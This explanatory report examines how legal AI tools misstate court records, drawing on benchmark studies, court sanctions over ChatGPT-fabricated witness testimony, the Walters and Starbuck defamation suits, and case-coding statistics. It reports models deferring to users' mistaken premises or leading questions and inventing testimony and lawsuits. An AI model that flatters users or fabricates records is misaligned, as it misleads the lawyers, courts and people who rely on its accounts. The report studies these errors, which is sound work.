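A wrong answer about a case can come from an error in retrieval, reading or writing. In a retrieval error, the software fetches the wrong documents or misses one that matters, such as the appeal ruling in the Rivera file. In a reading error, the model has the right page but draws a conclusion that the page does not support, as with *Bragg*. In a writing error, each statement may be correct, but the model leaves out or rewords something the reader needs.

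Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved and judged what had contributed to the mistake. The columns add up to more than 100% because one answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw's tool | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, place or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
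| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was retrieval, while Westlaw's tool more often retrieved useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Reasoning errors, the category that includes *Bragg*, affected roughly 40 of the Westlaw tool's 202 answers. An unknown share of those errors were confusions about who was speaking. The researchers partly had to guess at the causes, because they could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received.

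One answer from Lexis+ AI combined two errors: the search found an irrelevant case, and the model then misread it. Magesh and colleagues had asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case from a federal court in Virginia and attributed it to him. Its summary then implied that a Judge Ellis had made the decision, although Judge Brinkema wrote it.

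Retrieval can also fail when a passage matches the topic of a question but the people in it have different roles. *CANLEGALRAGBENCH* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tests search and answer-writing using Canadian case law. One of its questions comes from someone whose former partner keeps entering their home. Two of the search systems returned a murder case in which the police had entered the accused's home without permission. A model that relied on this passage would apply rules about police searches to a dispute between former partners.

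### How far the 2024 results still apply

The legal tools in Magesh's study have changed since 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study "old and outdated" and says that people who cite it against vendors in 2026 are "foolish and cringe". It argues that the study was already behind the technology when it came out and that both legal products and general models are now much better, but it gives no measurements of the improvement. It also rejects the claim that current tools never hallucinate.

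The objection is a good reason not to quote 17% or 33% as the error rate of any current product. Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during their test. The objection weakens the examples less, because they show that a tool can still attribute a party's words to the court when it has the right passage. The 2024 figures don't show how often this happens now.

LLRX also traces how vendors changed their claims. In spring 2024, LexisNexis promised "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" in a blog post. The page now has "Trustworthy" instead of "Hallucination-Free". The original post explained that the promise covered the linked citations and was not a promise of perfection. The *Bragg* answer would meet that definition, because its citation leads to a real case.

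Five later studies provide evidence, but none tested the commercial legal research tools on sale in late 2026. The newest large model in any of them is GPT-5.4.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether newer models invent fewer citations. The Princeton researchers gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of their citations wrong. The error rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to check.

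These figures show that progress has not been steady, but they measure a different error from the one in *Bragg*. The Princeton team counted a citation as wrong only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. A real case cited for something the court never said counted as correct, so a model could present every losing argument as a ruling and still get a perfect score.

The same study tested whether models can catch errors in other people's citations. The team inserted errors into half of 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, and added 300 statements of what a case had decided, which language models had written for an earlier study. With access to search tools, GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors, with an F1 of 60.5%. Those figures imply a precision of about 48%, so roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.

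GPT-5 caught 84.0% of the errors in which a real case did not support the statement attached to it, the category closest to *Bragg*. This is less impressive than it sounds because a checker that rejected all 300 model-written statements would have caught every error in that part of the test. Liu and colleagues at Princeton checked those statements by hand and could confirm only 42 as correct.

### Reading errors when the right documents are supplied

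To test whether better search would remove most of these errors, Zhao and colleagues gave models only passages from documents that experts had selected as relevant, and compared the results with those from an ordinary search. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the benchmark's 532 questions from real cases, in the style of lawyers and members of the public. Law students and a paralegal found the relevant documents and edited reference answers drafted by another model.

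An automatic grader then split each answer into claims and checked them against the documents. It marked 23% to 29% of the claims as unsupported when the models relied on search, and 20% to 25% even when they had the expert-selected documents.

But many of the flags were the grader's mistakes. The researchers examined 25 flagged claims from Gemma 4-E4B, a small open model that had received the expert-selected documents. They assigned 26 labels, because one claim fitted two categories.

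| Result of the hand check | Labels |
|---|---|
| The automatic grader was wrong | 11 |
| Minority opinion, non-binding text or case-specific reasoning presented as binding law | 3 |
| Law misapplied | 3 |
| Rule made stricter or looser | 2 |
| People or bodies confused with each other | 2 |
| Wrong document cited | 2 |
| Answer overlooked something that the documents contained | 2 |
| Section number misread | 1 |

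The three claims in the second row are upgrade errors. In one, the model mistook a minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* for the binding majority opinion. Judges of the same court wrote both opinions in the same judgment, so a label such as "Supreme Court decision" on the retrieved passage would not have prevented the mistake. The model had to identify which group of judges wrote the passage. In one of the claims that confused people or bodies, the model gave an applicant a responsibility that the document assigned to a government commission.

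The grader flagged about 20% of Gemma's claims, so three upgrade errors among 25 flagged claims would mean about one in 40 claims overall. With so few cases, the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The researchers hand-checked only flagged claims, and an automatic grader might well have accepted a sentence like the one about *Bragg*, which shares most of its words with its source.

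The researchers also checked 25 flagged claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had relied on search. The grader had flagged fifteen of them by mistake, and none of the 25 was an upgrade error of this kind. One claim attributed a British Columbia court's decision to the Yukon courts. The difference between three upgrade errors in one sample and none in the other could easily be chance. Both models are also small or have newer successors.

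Zhao and colleagues expected experts to take less time judging whether retrieved documents were relevant than doing the original research, but the judging took longer, at over an hour per question.

### Recognising a reversed or incomplete summary

Models might be better at catching some of these errors in a finished summary than at avoiding them while writing one. *TriBench-Ko*, the Korean benchmark of true-or-false judgments, includes a test of this. In one case, a person with low cognitive functioning had signed a mortgage contract. The lower court accepted the contract, but the Supreme Court held that it was void because the person could not understand what it meant, and sent the case back. One false summary states that the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court.

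A.X-3.1-Light, a small Korean model, accepted this summary, but it answered "yes" to every question in the benchmark, so its answer is almost no evidence of how well it had read the judgment. Stronger models did much better on similar false statements. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 0.933 on items with invented or distorted content across the benchmark's four tasks, which range from checking summaries to finding precedents. This suggests that a good model will usually notice a reversed outcome when it has both the judgment and the summary.

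Omissions were much harder to catch. Across all four tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.533 on them and the 13 models averaged 0.450, with the worst results in finding precedents. On summaries alone, the models averaged 86% accuracy for invented or distorted content but only 60% for omissions, barely above the 58% they would get by always giving the more common answer. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, accepted a summary that correctly described the mortgage contract as void but omitted the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. The wording of the question may explain part of the low score on summaries, because the benchmark's sample prompts for this case ask whether the summary is accurate, and a reader could fairly answer "yes" for a summary that is true but incomplete.

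The omission still matters to someone who relies on the Korean summary, because they would not learn why the lower court's reasoning failed and might quote that reasoning elsewhere.

The benchmark also tests whether a leading question changes the answer. In one version, the user suggests that the lower court's ruling is more persuasive, then asks whether the summary is accurate. The suggestion has no bearing on what the Supreme Court decided. GPT-5.4 scored 0.830 on the items testing this weakness, and the 13 models averaged 0.645.

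### When the supplied text is wrong

A model that reads a document accurately will still give a wrong answer if the document is misleading. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about European Union legislation. Each question concerns two laws, one of which repeals, corrects, extends or otherwise changes the effect of the other.

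The models answered from memory, then with the real texts, then with altered ones. The alterations suggested a wrong answer without stating it, for example by changing the date a law took effect. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

| Model | From memory | With the real texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
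| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The two larger models scored lower than that on altered texts because the changes led them to particular wrong answers. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models rely too readily on legal authority, and that larger models can be more prone to this.

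Whether this is a fault depends on the task, since someone who asks what a court file contains wants the model to follow the file. Some models also show the weakness outside law. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 18.8% with altered medical texts, although gpt-oss still scored 54.8%.

The results with the real texts may be more informative for court records. When one law repeals another, a later document changes the standing of an earlier one, much as an appeal ruling can vacate a finding. Given both texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 98.8% of the questions about explicit repeals, while Llama 3.1 correctly answered 62.1%. A capable model can therefore work out such a change when given both documents, but in a case file the software would first have to find the later one.

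### Summaries written for one side

A summary can mislead through what it includes, even when every statement in it is accurate and attributed to the right speaker. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, asked two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3, to summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court for different readers. The prompts gave the model the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the sides, or no role. Both models now have successors.

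Summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes generally included fewer of the facts in the decision than summaries for judges or for no specified reader. Length doesn't explain this, since o1's summaries of criminal cases for defence lawyers averaged 670 words, about twice as many as its summaries for no specified reader.

The prompts explain much of the difference, though. They required impartiality when the model wrote for a judge, but when it wrote for a defence lawyer they required arguments that supported the client, facts to back them up, and replies to likely counterarguments. The models largely followed these instructions, so the experiment does not show that they would slant a summary towards a user who asked for a neutral one.

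The evidence on favouritism is also mixed. Cho and colleagues used other models to calculate a simple score:

favourability = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

A score of 0 means the summary treats the two kinds of fact equally. Summaries for defence lawyers scored 0.012 or 0.041, depending on which model did the grading. Summaries with no role scored 0.047 or 0.048, which is slightly more favourable to the defence. Yet three people with Swiss legal training, who read summaries of ten cases, judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, and fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. The wording and the added arguments may have swayed them more than the choice of facts. The readers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 on criminal cases and 0.28 on private ones.

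Asking a model to anticipate counterarguments brings a further risk that the study did not measure. The resulting text mixes what the court decided with arguments that the model composed and nobody made in the case. A colleague who later finds it under the heading "Summary of the judgment" can tell which parts came from the court only by the wording. A second model that shortens the summary for a database may remove that wording.

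## Court cases and complaints about AI accounts of the record

Some errors in AI-written accounts of a case are discovered only after someone files the text in court. In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held defence lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt because his opening brief in a murder appeal, which he had used ChatGPT to prepare, described testimony that nobody had given.

### Invented witnesses in a New Mexico murder appeal

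Aarons represented Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving life in prison for murdering the mother of his children. An appeal court normally relies on the trial transcript and the lawyers' descriptions of it rather than hearing witnesses, so a false description can change what the judges think the jury heard.

In *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters that Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. Aarons told the justices on 21 August that he had presumed ChatGPT would produce "a bulletproof summary".

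Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the court named four "wholly fabricated witnesses" in its order, two of them police officers. The court also listed false testimony that the brief attributed to three other people. According to the brief, Danny Stanton testified that Sandoval had threatened him, Linda Stanton testified about threats to her husband, and Mariah Chavez described the shooter's clothing and appearance.

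All of this is fabrication, but it is harder to catch when the witness is real. A search of the transcript for an invented officer's name would find nothing. A search for a real witness finds genuine testimony, and someone has to read all of it to learn that the witness never mentioned a threat. Internet For Lawyers, a legal training provider, reports that at least one of the people given false testimony had testified at the trial. Inventing testimony for a real witness is not a wrong-speaker error as defined earlier, because the statement itself is made up.

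The distinction is easy to lose in a retelling. *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal* (Cole, 2026) describes both Stantons as made-up people, but the court's list of fabricated witnesses does not include them.

The invented threat appeared in the defence's own brief and made the defendant look worse, so a lawyer trying to deceive the court would be unlikely to have made it up. The invention fits better with Aarons's admission that he had not checked the brief's facts or legal authorities before signing it.

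According to Cole, the judges noticed the false testimony and ordered Aarons to explain it. KANW (2026), a New Mexico radio station, reported the contempt finding on 26 August, and the court issued its written order on 9 September. The court fined Aarons $5,000, referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board and barred him from appearing before the court until any disciplinary case ends. It also struck out all the briefs in the appeal and appointed the public defender's office to represent Sandoval, so the appeal has to start again with new briefs.

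### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI* began with a request to summarise a complaint. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. The foundation alleged that his investigation of it violated its rights.

Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but when he tried again it described a different lawsuit, in which the foundation's founder accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling the group's money while serving as its treasurer and chief financial officer. The real complaint did not mention Walters or embezzlement, and Walters had never held either post.

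ChatGPT made up this claim too, but it presented it as an allegation, which is the right status for a claim in a complaint. It described Walters as accused of embezzlement, not guilty of it. A checker that looked only for words like "accused" or "alleges" would have passed the summary even though the allegation did not exist.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI for three separate reasons:

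- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl had the real complaint. He soon worked out that the story was untrue and never published it.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The judge found no evidence of negligence. She also treated Walters as a public figure, who had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
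- Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

None of these reasons depends on the summary being accurate. It would be wrong to report that the court found ChatGPT's account of the complaint accurate, or that it held that chatbot output can never be defamatory. The first reason depends heavily on what Riehl knew, and another reader might not have had the real complaint or any reason to doubt the summary.

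### Errors in judges' own orders

Aarons's invented testimony stayed in a brief, which is one side's account, but in a Georgia murder case invented legal authorities got into a judge's order. Assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie drafted a proposed order denying Hannah Payne a new trial, and ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that she acknowledged using AI to draft it. The trial judge adopted much of her text, including fabricated citations, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026).

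By signing the prosecutor's proposal, the judge adopted its reasoning as the court's, so a reader who attributed the citations to the court would have been correct. The problem was fabricated citations, which the judge's name made more believable.

The Georgia Supreme Court noticed incorrect citations when it heard Payne's appeal. In May 2026 it vacated the order and sent the case back, as Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports. The court also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months.

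Two federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 after their staff had used AI. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a decision refusing to dismiss a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. A lawyer had pointed out that the decision attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of some cited cases. A misstated outcome is an upgrade error if it presents an argument the court rejected as one it accepted.

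In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The original order listed plaintiffs who were not in the case and attributed quotations to the complaint that did not appear in it. The state's lawyers also objected that it relied on declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) from four people, none of which were in the record. The original order is the closest judicial counterpart to the New Mexico brief because it appeared to rest on sworn evidence that nobody had filed.

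Both judges explained the errors to Senator Charles Grassley in October 2025. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

A fake case can also enter legal databases after a judge has exposed it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely known case of this kind, Judge Castel fined lawyers who had cited fictional cases. He attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion with a do-not-cite watermark. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis loaded the fake case's full text and added links to its citations. Within days they had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, as an example of the danger.

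### Starbuck v. Google and the status of a claim

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, according to *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him.

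He also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) explains that this theory is meant to prove actual malice, which Walters could not show.

Judge Adams called the theory "sensational" but wrote that it would be premature, before any discovery, to rule out that the tool "can review and understand its own programming". She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Starbuck's claims about what Bard wrote and why remain allegations, which he can now try to prove.

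"A Delaware court found that Google's chatbot defamed Starbuck" would therefore be an upgrade error, as would "a judge ruled that Google's AI can understand its own programming". The second is also a wrong-speaker error, because it attributes Starbuck's theory to the judge. Both mistakes would be easy to make from a short extract, since the words about programming are Judge Adams's own.

The chatbot generated the claim about bias, Starbuck repeated it in his lawsuit, the judge described his allegation, and a reporter described the ruling. A summary that omits all these attributions presents a chatbot's output as a fact about how Google built its model. Making the same mistake with the accusations of assault would repeat the statements that Starbuck is suing over.

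Claims Journal also mentions an earlier suit in which Starbuck objected to a statement by Meta's chatbot that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The article calls the statement false without attributing that judgment to Starbuck, and says he later dropped the case. The reporter may have had good independent grounds for calling the statement false, but a reader could not cite the lawsuit as a finding that it was false.

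A defamation claim against an AI company survived in *Starbuck* and another failed in *Walters*, but the rulings do not necessarily conflict. Judge Adams ruled in *Starbuck* before discovery, whereas Judge Cason had evidence in *Walters* of what Riehl knew, what OpenAI had done and whether Walters had lost anything. A database that recorded only which side won would omit this difference.

### Charlotin's database

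Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains the best-known list of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. According to UNC Law Library, it contained 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026, before the New Mexico ruling. About 60% involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. The list also includes cases from other countries.

UNC Law Library also counted the decisions to which Lexis and Westlaw had attached a warning about suspected AI-generated citations.

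| Collection | US total | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database, start of June 2026 | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis, 5 June 2026 | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw, 5 June 2026 | 797 | 645 | 152 |

The three collections have nearly the same number of federal cases, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. One likely reason is that many state trial-court orders never reach the commercial databases. The collections also have different criteria for inclusion, so none of these figures is a complete count.

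For each case, Charlotin records the court, the date, who used AI, the tool if known, the kind of error and any penalty. Errors include fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law. He also notes what the error concerned, usually case law but sometimes an exhibit or a filing.

These categories usefully separate fabrication from misrepresentation, but they don't record changes in a statement's legal status. A real case cited as if the court had accepted the losing side's argument would count as misrepresented, and so would one cited for a rule that is slightly too broad. Only the first is an upgrade error, and a researcher would have to read each decision to tell the two apart.

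Lexis plans to label four kinds of suspected hallucination: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding from a real case. An answer like the one about *Bragg*, which attributed a company's announcement to the court, might fit the fourth label. No label covers invented testimony or an allegation reported as a finding, because all four concern legal authority, not the facts of the case.

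Judges don't always describe such errors in enough detail to classify them. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court in North Carolina reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, over an AI-drafted brief. The court's conclusion refers to "fabricated quotations and misstatements of case holdings". A researcher would need to compare the brief with the cited cases to learn whether any of the misstatements presented a party's argument as a ruling.

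### Why incidents cannot give an error rate

The error rate can't be calculated without the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody knows because most filers don't disclose how they wrote a document. A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI tools make more errors, that more people use them, or that judges and opponents check more carefully. Similarly, the 60% share for people without lawyers covers only those who got caught, and doesn't show that they make more errors per filing than lawyers do.

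Also, an error enters a list like Charlotin's only if someone files the text, someone else notices the error, and a court writes about it. Opponents have a strong reason to look for errors, but they can miss even plain fabrication. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for briefs full of invented quotations and citations. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the court awarded the other side no fees or costs, partly because that side's lawyer had not reported the fabrications and seemed unaware of them until the court acted.

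When an opponent does notice a problem, the lawyer responsible may confidently deny it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes another California case in which one side complained that two cited cases did not exist. Bonar, the lawyer who had cited them, called both "valid, published precedents" and supplied further citation details.

Upgrade errors are less likely to enter these lists. If a lawyer in the Rivera case cited the May 2023 order as a finding that Northfield knew in March, a citation checker would accept the citation, but Northfield's lawyers would probably object. An insurer or a journalist could rely on the same error outside court with no opponent there to notice it. The small number of upgrade errors in court decisions is therefore weak evidence that models rarely make them.

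New rules aimed at hallucinations may also miss errors about the record. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording covers citations to law, so a lawyer could comply while misreporting what a witness said at trial.

Reports of even well-documented incidents seldom include the full prompt, the model's version and the documents it received. Aarons supplied a transcript, but the public accounts don't establish how much of it ChatGPT processed or what he asked for. The model may have invented witnesses despite having the relevant pages, which would be a failure to report the record it had. Or it may have filled gaps where pages were missing, which better software for supplying documents might prevent.

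*Walters* is more informative because Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT became evidence. The model summarised the complaint accurately when he pasted in the text, and invented a lawsuit when he gave it only a link. The conversation shows what he did differently before each result, but not how often either would occur, because it was a single conversation with a 2023 model.

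## Consequences for research and oversight that use court records

An allegation mistakenly entered as a finding can go unnoticed in a dataset of thousands of court records, because there is usually no opposing lawyer or judge to check the dataset as they would a court brief.

Empirical legal scholars, who study courts by counting features of many cases, have strong reasons to use language models to read those cases. Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Lawma* that research assistants can label dozens of examples an hour, which makes projects with many thousands of documents largely impractical. They cite a study of corporate charters that estimated human coders would have cost about ten times as much as ChatGPT. They also cite scholars who used GPT models to extract the factors that predict whether a police stop was constitutional.

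Journalists, regulators and others who investigate companies, including AI developers, usually want to know what one firm did. A lawsuit can reveal internal emails and sworn answers that the firm would never have published. It is unclear how many of these readers use language models, but they have the same long files to read.

### How accurately models code cases

Coding a case means answering a fixed question about it, such as whether the court reversed the decision below. Dominguez-Olmedo's team took 260 such questions from two databases that scholars use to study the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts. Each model read the majority opinion and chose from a list of answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial model in the test, matched the databases 78% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 40%. Lawma 8B, a small open model that the team trained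 on these questions, scored 87%. Newer commercial models may now score as well.

These averages hide large differences between questions. When asked whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. The model has to work out what one court did from another court's opinion, a task that legal research tools also got wrong. But deciding what counts as "liberal" is also hard, so confusion between courts may explain only part of the result.

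People also disagree about some of the answers. Human coders agreed 97.6% of the time on the general subject of an appeal, and Lawma 8B matched the database on 93.2% of cases. On a question about the weight of the evidence, the published example closest to fact-finding, coders agreed only 76% of the time and Lawma 8B matched the database on 78.7% of cases. Researchers can't expect a model to settle a question when trained people disagree on the answer a quarter of the time.

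A dataset's labels can also mislead someone who reuses them. *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) presents 471 negligence cases, mostly appeals, from Arkansas, Illinois and New Mexico. Three law students marked passages as facts, procedural history, relevant precedents, application of law to facts, or outcome. They had no label for allegations or testimony. The team chose appeals partly so that the facts would already be "established". This is reasonable after a trial, but in an appeal from the dismissal of a complaint, the "facts" may only be allegations that the court assumes are true.

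Even the outcome label has two meanings. In the 26 cases from the Illinois Claims Court, which hears claims against the state, "affirm" means the court accepted the claim and "reverse" means it rejected the claim. Counting "affirm" across the whole collection therefore mixes seven successful claims with appeals that upheld a lower court.

Sesodia and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, could summarise a case from its citation alone. The models rarely produced more than the citation, so researchers who want a model to code a cited case should supply the text of the case.

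### How small errors distort rare outcomes

Suppose a researcher uses a model to estimate how often courts find misconduct by a company. The researcher gives it 10,000 decisions, 5% of which contain such a finding. The model's sensitivity (recall) is 95%. Its specificity, the share of decisions without a finding that it correctly leaves unflagged, is also 95%.

Of the 500 decisions that contain a finding, the model flags 475. Of the 9,500 that don't, it wrongly flags 5%, which is also 475. It therefore reports 950 findings, or 9.5% of all decisions, and half of them are wrong. If *p* is the true share:

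observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

0.095 = 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05

For nine out of ten flagged decisions to be right, specificity would have to rise to about 99.4%.

As with the veterans' decisions, overall accuracy can hide such errors. *Lawma* includes an appeals-court task in which almost every case has the same answer, so it balances the test by keeping only 0.13% of the cases with that answer. Lawma 8B scored 91.7% on the balanced sample and 100.0% after the score was adjusted to the natural mix of cases. Together, these scores imply that the model missed about one in six of the rare cases, although that estimate is based on a few dozen cases at most.

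A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true share. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

observed share = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, p = (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.045 / 0.90 = 0.05, the correct 5%.

The formula corrects the total, but it doesn't identify which 475 of the 950 flagged decisions are wrong, so it doesn't help an investigator who wants to name companies.

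The result also depends on how precisely the researcher knows the error rates. If a model correctly handles 190 of 200 decisions that contain no finding, its estimated specificity is 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 92% and 98%. With the same 9.5% observed share, the corrected share would be 1.7% if specificity is 92% and 8.1% if it is 98%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled examples were typically enough to train a small model to beat the commercial ones, but measuring a rare outcome precisely can take many more.

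If a model's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. The model then flags decisions with and without a finding at the same rate, so its output contains no information about the true share.

The correction can also create a false difference between courts. Suppose courts A and B each supply half of the decisions, and each finds misconduct in 5% of its own. Judges in court B begin their decisions with long accounts of the complaint, which the model often mistakes for findings. The model's sensitivity is 95% for both courts, but its specificity is 98% for court A and 92% for court B, an average of 95%.

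| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 5% | 5% |
| Share the model reports | 6.65% | 12.35% |
| Share after correction with the average specificity | 1.8% | 8.2% |

The average of the corrected shares is still 5%, but court B appears to find misconduct more than four times as often as court A. The same error would inflate the apparent rate of misconduct findings against a company whose opponents write unusually detailed complaints. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the error rates separately for each court or type of defendant, but they need a large hand-checked sample for each.

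### Musk v. OpenAI

A single lawsuit can be just as easy to misread. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that its leaders had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a nine-person advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict.

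The jury answered only questions about the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. Local News Matters reports that the trial covered three of Musk's dozens of claims and that other claims and counterclaims remained. Musk announced that he would appeal.

Musk's central accusation remained a claim after the verdict, because neither the jury nor the judge decided whether it was true. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* quotes him as saying afterwards that Altman and Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, "did in fact enrich themselves by stealing a charity", but the words "in fact" don't make the accusation a finding.

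The best-known testimony came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who said he had gathered evidence for the board that Altman, the chief executive, displayed a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he confirmed writing a 2023 memo containing that phrase and said he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Altman gave a different account, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

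Altman's cross-examination shows how a lawyer's question can be confused with the witness's answer. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk's lawyer suggested to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," which is sworn testimony that he had heard the accusation but not that it was true.

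The judge's remarks are the easiest to misuse. In an order refusing Musk an injunction, she called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Later, in January 2026, while explaining why a jury should hear the dispute, she said there was "plenty of evidence" suggesting that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, as New India Abroad reports. In May, after the verdict, she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026), but that finding was about the deadline. A search for her views on the evidence could return the January and May remarks together, and they would seem to contradict each other.

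| Statement | Correct label | What a reader might conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" | Musk's claim, which the verdict left undecided | A court found that they stole from a charity |
| Altman displayed a "consistent pattern of lying" | Sutskever's accusation, which he testified about and Altman contested | A court found that Altman lied |
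| There was "plenty of evidence" of assurances about the nonprofit | The judge's reason for sending the dispute to a jury | The judge found that OpenAI made a promise and broke it |
| Musk sued too late | The advisory jury's finding, which the judge accepted | The court found that OpenAI kept its promises |

The jury's verdict in the last row was only advisory. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), the law professor Shari Diamond explains that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. A database should therefore record the judge's acceptance as the decision and the jury's verdict as a step towards it.

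People also confuse allegation with proof. In June 2026 another federal judge dismissed a lawsuit in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge dismissed it because xAI had "failed to plausibly allege" that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) instead reported that xAI "failed to prove" that OpenAI had induced a former engineer to take the trade secrets. xAI didn't have to prove anything at that stage, so a model that summarised the newspaper article faithfully would repeat the error.

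### What each error costs

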